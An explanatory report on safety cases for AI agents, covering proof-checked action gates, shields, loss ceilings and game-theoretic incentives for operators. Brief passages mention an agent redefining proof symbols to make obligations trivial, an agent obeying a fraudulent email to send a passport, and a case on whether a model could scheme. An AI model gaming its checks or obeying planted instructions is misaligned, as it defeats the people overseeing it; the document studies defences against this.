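# Safety cases for AI systems that combine formal guarantees with incentive analysis

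## What a safety case is, and why a proof of safety depends on people's choices

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades, and since 2024 AI developers, governments and academics have been working out how to write them for AI systems. The argument can include a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system will stay within specified limits. Every such proof starts from assumptions, and some of them are about what people and firms will choose to do, for instance that a company will keep a safety check in place when removing it would save money. Incentive analysis uses tools from economics to study whether those people and firms have reason to choose as the proof assumes. Formal guarantees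 and incentive analysis have developed in separate literatures, and no published safety case yet includes both in full.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can rely on. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a model fails forty hacking exercises, and its developer claims that it cannot help a criminal break into a bank. The developer has to argue that the exercises were no harder than a real break-in and that the testers elicited the model's best performance. Authors sometimes leave this step out. For example, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling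 Arguments*, object to a published template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without any reasoning to connect them.

Authors usually draw a safety case as a tree. The top claim, that the system is safe enough, splits into narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. In goal structuring notation, a widely used convention, a rectangle holds a claim and a parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a claim into narrower ones. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption, which authors state but do not argue for. The drawing helps a reviewer point to a specific flaw, such as a weak test or a set of sub-claims that could all be true while the claim above them is false.

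*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds objectives and scope to arguments and evidence as parts of a safety case, and sketches a case for a large language model in which both are specific. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and allows for about a year of expected improvement in how people prompt it and build software around it. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The system is presumed unsafe throughout, until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

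### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a move from rules to goals. The regulator sets the goal, and the firm, which knows its own plant best, has to show how it meets that goal. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In aviation, the case comes at the end of a longer process, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out in eight steps. Engineers describe the aircraft's surroundings, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check the finished system against them. The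 case then supports the decision to put the aircraft into service.

Safety cases are less certain to improve safety than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, not because of conclusive evidence. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they work, and that the nature of risk makes better evidence hard to produce. Safety cases can also decay into paperwork, a problem highlighted by the review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

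The 2024 proposals applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In March of that year, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a six-step procedure. A developer defines the whole system it wants to deploy, names the outcomes that must not happen, justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and then estimates the risk from the parts interacting. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four families. A developer can argue that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so given the measures around it (control), or that it could but will not (trustworthiness), or the developer can rely on AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers (deference). A proof that a checking program blocks forbidden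 actions would support a control argument. The paper's appendix also has entries for formal certification and for incentives, but it covers the incentives of AI systems, not those of the companies that run them.

In October, Buhl and colleagues described an institutional process in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The UK AI Security Institute adopted safety cases as a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Google DeepMind (2025) required a governance body to approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before its general release. Under the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches a critical capability level defined by the company, a safety case informs the assessment of the risk that remains after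 safeguards.

In 2026 the practice is still underdeveloped. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and could not establish whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. They attributed the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to one company. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took from the first design onwards, whereas much of the frontier AI work argues, at release, that testers found nothing wrong.

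The Gemini case relied on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. This premise was the basis for the claim that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth. In one of their objections, the reviewers challenged the premise with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in August 2012, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without anyone there hiding anything. The objection would stand even if the tests of the model were flawless, because it concerns an assumption about how organisations behave.

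### Every proof has an "if" in it

Mathematics moves this weakness but doesn't remove it, because a proof about an AI system always has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system stays in allowed states". The allowed states are the conditions of the system and its surroundings that a specification permits. A specification gives a precise statement, in a formal language, of what must hold.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is a good example because it is unusually explicit about its assumptions. It describes a gate, a component that checks each action of an AI agent before it takes effect and blocks those that fail the check. Its central theorem states that, under four assumptions labelled A1–A4, the agreed constraints hold at every instant for any sequence of requests, even from a malicious agent. A1 is that the proof checker accepts only true statements.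 A2 is that the mathematical model of each tool includes every state the tool could bring about, including intermediate ones. A3 is that the system starts in a permitted state and that the gate's own housekeeping keeps it in one. A4 is that the gate actually runs the published procedure, so that the action that takes effect is the one it checked.

Those four yield a result about the gate's records. A record of a payment within budget does not establish that the payment service charged no extra fee. Ciliberto and colleagues remark that a proof connects a system to a model of the system, never the model to the world. To extend the result to the world, they need the records to remain accurate and the constraints on the records to be strong enough to give the protection people wanted. They also assume that the agent can act only through the gate, which lets one argument cover every possible agent.

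When an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Experience in aviation suggests that failed assumptions are where to expect trouble. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements themselves, or in the assumptions about the world and the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

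The assumptions can be technical or behavioural. A technical assumption concerns software, hardware or the model of the world, while a behavioural assumption concerns what a person or organisation will choose to do. Clymer and colleagues include a purely behavioural one among their examples of what a developer must justify before deployment: "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". Many assumptions are a mix of both. For example, the assumption that the agent can act only through the gate depends on network settings, which an engineer can inspect, and on whoever controls those settings choosing not to change them later.

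Write T for all the technical assumptions together and B for all the behavioural ones. If T and B jointly imply that a limit holds, then a breach requires at least one of them to fail, so

P(breach) ≤ P(T fails) + P(B fails).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a technical failure over a year is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that somebody bypasses the gate is 1 in 10. The bound is then 0.1001. Making the software ten times more reliable lowers it only to 0.10001. Nearly all of the doubt comes from B, and better proofs do not make a bypass less likely.

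Design can remove the need for B to some extent. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, the parties use remote attestation, a hardware-backed report of which software is running, so that they need not trust whoever hosts the gate. The gate also holds the credentials for making payments, but the payment provider must then refuse instructions that arrive by any other route. This moves the assumption to another firm, which is progress if that firm has less to gain by breaking it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that a named party take responsibility for each condition that remains, but they caution that an agreement to answer for a failure is no substitute for evidence that the failure will not occur. For software, such evidence might be a code audit, but for a firm that has yet to decide how it will act, a large part of the evidence has to be what the firm stands to gain or lose.

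### The refund agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that pays refunds on behalf of many small online shops, using the shops' money. The company is the operator, which deploys the model in a service. A separate firm, the developer, built the model. Shoppers are the users, who make requests of the service, and some may file false claims.

The operator cannot rely much on the developer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component. The developer may also update the model without notice. So the operator puts its safety measures around the model. It installs a gate that enforces two rules: the agent may pay a refund only against a recorded order, and it may pay at most £10,000 a month without human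 review. Once that money is spent, every further claim that month waits for a human reviewer.

The operator can save £5,000 a month on reviewers by bypassing the gate and sending refunds straight to the payment service. The shops might not notice for some time, because refunds would still go out and customers would be content. Permitted behaviour is what a party must do or refrain from doing for the guarantee to apply. Here the operator must send every refund through the gate, so bypassing it is a departure from permitted behaviour.

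The technical assumptions include that the gate adds up correctly and that the payment service pays out exactly the amount on the instruction. The behavioural assumptions include that the operator uses the gate and that reviewers read carefully what they approve. A proof of the £10,000 limit need not assume that shoppers are honest, because it can cover every possible stream of claims, true or false. Shoppers' honesty affects how much of the £10,000 goes to people who are owed nothing.

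### The same example as a game

Economists analyse choices like the operator's with game theory. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of choices. Here the players are the operator and one shopper who is thinking of claiming £200 for a parcel that did arrive. The order is on record, so the gate's rule about recorded orders does not stop the claim. Suppose that the month's £10,000 is already spent, that a human reviewer would spot the lie, and that the shopper would then lose an account worth £50 to them. The table gives the operator's payoff first and the shopper's second, in pounds.

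| | Shopper files nothing | Shopper files the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses the gate** | 0, 0 | 0, −50 |
| **Operator goes around the gate** | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 200 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, taking the other player's choice as fixed. Going around the gate is the operator's best response whatever the shopper does, since £5,000 beats nothing in both columns. The shopper's best response varies: file nothing if the operator uses the gate, and file the false claim if it does not. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has exactly one, in which the operator goes around the gate and the shopper files the false claim. (Other games have several equilibria, or none unless players choose at random, as an inspector does who wants to keep a firm guessing.)

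The shops lose £200 in that equilibrium but do not appear in the table. They have no move to make, and the operator's payoff is the same whether or not somebody robs them. With the gate out of use, there is also no longer a proven limit on what the shops could lose in a month.

Real payoffs include more than review costs. An operator that fears for its reputation, or dislikes cheating its clients, would have lower payoffs in the bottom row. Suppose that going around the gate had an expected cost of £6,000, whatever the source. The operator's £5,000 would become a loss of £1,000, so its best response would be to use the gate. The shopper's payoffs would not change, but the shopper would then do best to file nothing. The rules would be incentive compatible, meaning that the permitted choice would be at least as good for each party as any other. The software, and any proof about the gate, would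 be the same in both versions of the game.

The operator's safety case therefore has two questions to settle. Does the £10,000 limit hold if everyone behaves as permitted? And will they?

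## Specifying allowed states and proving that an AI system stays in them

To prove that the refund agent stays within £10,000 a month, an engineer needs a precise statement of the limit, a description of what each payment can do, and a way to check the payments against the limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives these three parts general names and proposes a research programme around them. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

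"Guaranteed safe AI", their name for systems with all three, is less absolute than it sounds. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest kind they accept is an estimate of such a bound that is sure to become correct only as computing time grows without limit. Every guarantee is relative to the world model, which has to include all future effects that matter to the specification.

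Dalrymple and colleagues think this work is worthwhile because tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues place several earlier proposals in the same family, including one from 2023 by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-authored the 2024 paper. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted "provable contracts" to govern risky actions, with secure hardware permitting an action only after checking a proof that it complied with a formal specification. Proof-Carrying Contracts, a scheme by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, does something similar for agents that act through software tools.

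### Invariants

Most of these proofs rely on an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For the refund agent, let s be the total that the gate has committed this month. The invariant is s ≤ 10,000, and the proof is by induction:

1. At the start of the month s = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds now, and the gate admits a refund of q pounds only if s + q ≤ 10,000. Then it still holds after the refund.

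It therefore holds after any number of refunds. The argument does not depend on how the agent behaves, so it applies whether the agent is careful, confused or controlled by a fraudster.

A rule that looks sensible can fail the second step. If the gate checked only that no single refund exceeded £200, it would allow 51 refunds of £200, which total £10,200. The step can also fail because of timing. Suppose the gate adds a refund to the total only when the payment service confirms it, and the total is £9,900. The gate allows a refund of £100, then allows another £100 before the first is confirmed, because the recorded total is still £9,900. This brings the amount refunded to £10,100. To prevent this, the gate has to record each refund before sending it.

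### Proof-Carrying Contracts, step by step

With one number and one rule, an engineer can do the induction in advance for every possible refund. This becomes much harder when an agent has many tools, some information is hidden and outside services change while the agent works. Ciliberto and colleagues propose leaving the second step of the induction to the agent, which must prove it afresh for each proposed action. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which works for the agency.

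The parties begin by signing a contract in a formal language. It defines the possible states, which here are records of money committed, documents sent, hotels rated and hotels booked, together with the time and the contract's status. It also defines a constraint, C, that is true in the allowed states and false in all others. In the travel contract C has three clauses:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
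- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also lists the agent's tools, the part of the state the agent can see, a goal (three confirmed nights and a granted visa) and a deadline 30 days after signing. The gate holds €300 of the family's money, which it pays to the agency if the agent proves that the goal has been met.

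No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree on an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as the truth. A proof about ratings is then only about these recorded verdicts, and a hotel whose description misled the expert would still pass.

Each tool comes with a model, D(i, s, s′), of what it might do. The model lists every state s′ that could arise when the tool runs on input i from state s, including intermediate states and states that result from changes others make during the run. It may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not omit any that can.

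When the agent requests a tool call, the gate combines the constraint and the tool model into a statement called the obligation. In its simplest form it reads:

For every allowed state s that fits what the agent has seen, D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) is true for every such s′.

The last part is the induction step for this call. The model must include at least one outcome because, if there were none, it would be trivially true that all outcomes were allowed.

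The agent then has to supply a proof of the obligation, which it can write itself or get from a specialist theorem prover. Either source is acceptable because a small program checks every step. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical. The gate always writes the obligation itself, because an agent that could write its own might redefine a symbol to make a hard statement trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues, who use the proof language Lean, report that agents have already done this on a system that accepts Lean proofs.

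In their illustrative session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert has not rated the Belvedere, so the obligation is false and cannot be proved, and the gate does not make the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 from the record. It then requests the first night at the Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, for up to €900. The obligation now reduces to three facts: 8 is at least 7, 0 + 900 is at most 2,000, and booking a hotel does not send the passport to anyone. A one-line proof is enough, and the gate accepts it and makes the booking.

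Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an address other than the consulate's, and it tries to comply. The gate rejects that call too, without checking whether the email is fraudulent.

The world keeps changing while an agent writes a proof. Between calls, the gate runs its own control step, which waits if waiting is safe and otherwise corrects the state or closes the contract. The agent's proof must remain valid across a stated number of these steps. If they run out before the agent finishes, it must start again from newer information.

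Closing a contract can take time and money, so the constraint must keep some of both in reserve. The paper's example is an agent that runs cloud computing jobs. Let b be the bill so far, r the most that the jobs can cost per minute, h the minutes needed to shut them down and B the budget. The constraint is b + rh ≤ B, and the gate may wait another p minutes only if b + r(p + h) ≤ B. With a budget of €1,000, a rate of €10 a minute, a five-minute shutdown and waits of one minute, the gate waits as long as the bill is at most €940. If it finds a bill of €945, it stops the jobs, and the final bill cannot exceed €995. Similarly, the gate closes the travel contract and refunds the €300 while there is still time to do so before the deadline, or earlier if the consulate refuses the visa.

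The proof that the constraints hold at every instant is then the refund induction on a larger scale. The gate activates the contract only in an allowed state. From there, a proof that the gate checks once at startup shows that each control step preserves C, and the agent's proof shows that each tool call does too. A second theorem shows that a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays out from a state where the goal held, or it terminates as agreed. Neither theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip, because an agent that finds no proofs does no work, though it also does no harm within the contract's terms.

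### From the records to the world

These results about the gate's records also apply to the family's money and passport if three conditions hold. Coverage requires that the tool models omit no state that can arise. Fidelity requires that the records stay accurate while everything runs. Adequacy requires that an allowed state in the records gives people the protection they wanted.

Payments show how this works in numbers. For each payment instruction j, let r_j be the amount that the gate has reserved in its ledger, u_j the spending limit that the payment provider has issued and a_j the amount actually charged. Fidelity here means

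a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j for every j.

Summed over all instructions, charges are at most reservations. The constraint keeps total reservations within the budget, so total charges stay within it too, which proves adequacy.

The first inequality depends on the provider refusing any charge that exceeds the limit once fees are included. If a provider tolerated overruns of 5%, the gate would have to reserve €945 for the €900 booking. The second inequality depends on the gate reserving money before it issues an instruction, and on only the gate being able to issue instructions.

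The refund operator may be tempted to send a refund around the gate, which would violate this second inequality. That refund would be an instruction with a positive limit u_j but no reservation, so r_j = 0. The gate's ledger would still show a total below £10,000.

Ciliberto and colleagues rule out the same failure on the agent's side by running the agent in a sealed environment where it can act only through the gate. The operator is outside that environment, and only the payment provider can refuse the operator's instructions.

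Fidelity also depends on what people take a record to mean. If a hotel cancels a reservation, a record that the booking service confirmed the room is still true, because it describes a past event, but a record that the hotel is holding the room becomes false. Whoever writes the contract has to choose what the record means and find someone who can keep it true in that sense.

### Rules and shields

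Most tools for restricting agents use fixed rules instead of proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their gate with several, including CaMeL (2025), which separates an agent's planning from the untrusted data it reads, and FORGE (2026), which authorises calls by rules about what the agent has done so far. These systems can guarantee that an agent obeys the rules even if it is malicious, but not that obeying the rules keeps the world in an allowed state. Whoever writes the rules has to check that in advance for every situation.

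A cautious rule author will forbid some safe actions. For example, a cap of €600 a night keeps a three-night stay within a €2,000 budget, but it also forbids one night at €900 followed by two at €500 each, which would cost €1,900. The paper proves that its obligation is the most permissive safe test possible, given the tool models and what the agent has seen. If no program can decide every obligation, any fixed safe rule must refuse some safe calls.

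This advantage helps little in simple cases. For the refund agent, a rule that compares the running total with the limit is already exact, so requiring the agent to prove a sum that the gate could compute itself would only add delay. Proofs are more useful when safety depends on hidden information or on many possible outcomes, but they are also harder to find in those cases. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, but they leave measurements of practical value to later work, including how often agents find proofs before their time runs out and how much useful work gets done.

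A shield also uses a model, but it computes the unsafe actions itself and blocks them. Researchers developed shields in the 2010s for systems with well-defined states, and *MENTOR* (2026) adapts them to agents built on language models. It treats a task as a game, uses the agent's tool calls and their outcomes to track the current position, and blocks calls that are unsafe there. One version acts while the model is writing the call, by changing the probabilities of the next words in the tool's name and inputs. The decisions follow fixed logic, but a second language model must first translate each call and outcome into events that the logic can process. If it mislabels an event, the shield applies correct logic to the wrong position, which is a failure of fidelity.

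*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect such trouble. A shield needs a model of the environment and a specification that a program can check against that model, and an agent built on a language model typically comes with neither. The paper recommends shields for what people can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and limits on permissions, and statistical reliability estimates for problems such as confident wrong answers. It found little work that combines the two. The refund agent needs both, because its developers can prove a bound on the monthly total but can only estimate whether a particular claim is honest.

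### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a guarantee proved about a model may not hold in the physical world, and gives the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no guarantee that it would land, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor was defective.

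*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. The reply adds a second layer of protection, a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands over to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. In one such design, the advanced controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps, which partly answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will hold only for short periods.

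This is a good answer for a power grid, where physics supplies the bounds and a backup can take over. It is weaker where an action cannot be undone, because a backup controller cannot recall a passport that has been emailed to a stranger. By the reply's own account, the approach suits fields with solid science and is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless large numbers average those actions out. The refund operator is a single firm making a single choice, so averaging does not help. A model that included everything the operator might do would include bypassing the gate, which would leave no limit to prove.

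Specifications can also omit important requirements. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports defects in security programs that AI coding agents wrote in a language with built-in proof tools, even though every required proof succeeded. In an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, one routine encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The specification had the same mistake, and ordinary tests with known answers exposed it.

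AI systems that write specifications tend to make them too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by models writing specifications in Dafny, another language with built-in proof tools. In 60 of them the specification was weak, meaning that it demanded less than the reference version, in 51 the proof did not go through, and in 4 the specification was trivial. The weak ones are the most worrying for a safety case, because the program often passes verification and nothing looks wrong. (The figures describe failures only, so they give no error rate for the models.)

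*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a specification need only describe the states to avoid, not everything people value, and that a written specification can at least be inspected. That paper and Ciliberto and colleagues both suggest using AI to search for cases that satisfy the specification but would still dismay the people who wrote it, such as the trip with mismatched dates. This should catch many omissions, but it cannot establish that none remain, so the claim that a specification is adequate will still rest partly on human review.

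Verified systems have also failed where they interact with other components. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, who traced failures in verified distributed systems to their specifications and to their interactions with unverified parts. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports an example from a system that controls what AI agents may do. One component labelled a permission "compute.exec", but the component that listed the permissions had no such label. Each worked correctly by itself, but together they refused a command that the specification allowed. The 188th randomly generated test revealed the mismatch. This error was safe, but a label mismatch could as easily have let through a forbidden command.

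The developers found the bug because their specification described both components and how they interacted, and because they tested the running system against it. Ciliberto and colleagues set a similar requirement for combining two verified modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. The existing proofs carry over only if running one module cannot cause changes that the other module's proof rules out.

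Dickson's last worry is that nobody can tell whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. If the shops trust the hardware, remote attestation can show them that the right gate is running, but it can't show that all their refunds pass through that gate.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for models and proofs. Another would train AI systems to use those tools to produce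 controllers that a verifier could check. The last would deploy a controller in a valuable application, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain.

The thesis also included an argument about the incentives of nations and leading AI companies. Dalrymple hoped the programme would help create a scientific consensus that AI inside such safeguards could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years, and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Given that consensus, cooperation would be an equilibrium under the thesis's modelling assumptions, and the major players could agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

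Most of this plan changed two years later. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that each recent frontier model had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools. It then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that this assumption proved false.

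Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026, under a new director, Nora Ammann. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the thesis changed because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient. Neither reason is a failure of the mathematics. ARIA dropped the part of its plan that required rival developers and governments to agree to restrict themselves, and expanded the part that engineers can build without such an agreement.

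Cybersecurity has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs on that scale took enormous human effort, which Ammann expects AI to reduce. As it does, she argues, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme funds ways for people to audit these. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

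## Setting a ceiling on losses

A loss ceiling is an upper limit on the harm or cost that may accumulate over a stated period. The refund agent's £10,000 a month is a hard cap, which the total never exceeds as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Many harms cannot be capped this way because no gate can count them as they happen. For those, a safety case can include a ceiling that holds with a stated probability or on average.

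### What each kind of ceiling supports

A hard cap supports the safety-case claim that no sequence of requests will take the recorded quantity past the limit. It does not limit unrecorded losses, such as a regular customer who leaves a shop after its refund agent rejects an honest request.

A probabilistic ceiling has the form P(L > c) ≤ δ, where L is the loss over the period, c is the ceiling and δ is a small probability. If c = £10,000 and δ = 1% for a period of one month, there is at least a 99% chance that the month's losses stay within £10,000. The ceiling does not limit the size of the loss in a month that exceeds it, which could be £11,000 or could exceed everything the operator owns.

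A ceiling on expected loss, E[L] ≤ c, limits the probability-weighted average loss. An average of £500 a month could mean losing £500 every month or losing £500,000 once in a thousand months. The ceiling does imply a weak probabilistic ceiling. Because losses are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(L ≥ k) ≤ E[L]/k, so with an average of £500, the chance of losing £50,000 or more in a month is at most 1%. Deriving a ceiling on expected loss from a probabilistic ceiling also requires a hard cap. If losses exceed c with probability at most δ and never exceed M, then E[L] ≤ c + δM.

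Expected loss is a natural measure where harm comes from many people misusing a model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate it for each route of attack as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

and attribute to the model only the increase over what would happen without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected harm is $1 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $2.25 million, of which $1.25 million is due to the model.

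The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to defend. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber estimate from global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

### Charging for risk before an action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies ideas from insurance to the gate. Each action with outside effects, such as a payment or an email, incurs a toll, which is a charge for its risk. The agent starts with a budget for tolls, and the gate blocks actions that the budget can't cover.

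The toll depends on a safe default, the action that serves the same intent with the least outside effect. For sending an email the default is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The contract fixes these defaults in advance. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the toll would choose a risky one, because the toll is a difference:

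toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default.

Both terms assume that the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards. The estimates can come from a simulator, a causal model or records of past actions. Suppose paying a doubtful refund has a risk of 60, and the default, queueing it for a reviewer, has a risk of 20 because reviewers sometimes approve false claims. The toll for paying is then 40. If an action is safer than its default, the toll is zero, so an agent cannot gain extra budget by reducing risk.

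"Risk" here is a number that summarises all the possible losses. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. CVaR can give contradictory results when a gate uses it repeatedly. The following example uses the worst half of outcomes and two fair coins, tossed one after the other.

| | First coin lands heads | First coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
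| **Plan A** | lose £10 for certain | lose nothing |
| **Plan B** | second coin decides: lose £12 or nothing | second coin decides: lose £2 or nothing |

Before the first toss, plan A has four equally likely losses of £10, £10, £0 and £0, so the worst half averages £10. Plan B's two worst losses are £12 and £2, which average £7, so B looks safer. After the first toss, A looks safer however the coin landed, because the worst-half averages are either £10 for A and £12 for B, or £0 for A and £2 for B. A gate that approved B because it looked safer would be certain to reverse that decision after the first toss.

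A time-consistent measure rules this out. If one plan will be at least as safe as another in every situation that can arise later, it must be rated at least as safe now. Chen gets this property by computing risk backwards, one step at a time. In the example, the calculation first replaces each second toss with its risk, which gives (10, 0) for A and (12, 2) for B. It then takes the worst half of those values, which is 10 for A and 12 for B, so A is now safer at both times. The method works because a plan that is no worse at one step cannot become worse at the step before.

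Chen's standard choice for the single step is the entropic measure,

risk of Y = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γY)],

where Y is the loss and γ > 0 sets the aversion to large losses. With γ = 0.05 per pound, a 10% chance of losing £10 has a risk of about £1.26, and a 1% chance of losing £100 has a risk of about £18.12. The expected loss is £1 in both cases.

### The budget theorem

Computing an exact toll for every action would take too long, so the gate uses an upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the gate executes the action and subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default, or asks a human.

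With a budget of 100 and three actions whose upper tolls are 40, 35 and 30, the gate admits the first, which leaves 60, and the second, which leaves 25. It blocks the third because 30 is more than 25. A later action with an upper toll of 20 could still go ahead.

Chen's theorem concerns the true tolls, which nobody observes. Let B be the starting budget, c₁, …, cₙ the true tolls of the executed actions, with negative ones counted as zero, and ĉ₁, …, ĉₙ their upper estimates. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate the gate makes is at least as large as the true toll. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

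c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The gate subtracts ĉₖ only when it fits, so the remaining budget is never negative.
2. The upper estimates of the executed actions therefore add up to B minus what remains, which is at most B. This is certain.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, each cₖ is at most ĉₖ, so the true tolls add up to no more than the estimates, and hence to no more than B.

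The theorem limits the total of the risk charges, but the money people lose can still exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is £20, and an action has a 1% chance of losing £100 while its default has no risk. The toll is £18.12, so a gate with an exact estimate admits the action. If the loss occurs, it is five times the budget, and the theorem still holds. The budget also leaves out the risk of the defaults, such as the 20 for queueing a refund.

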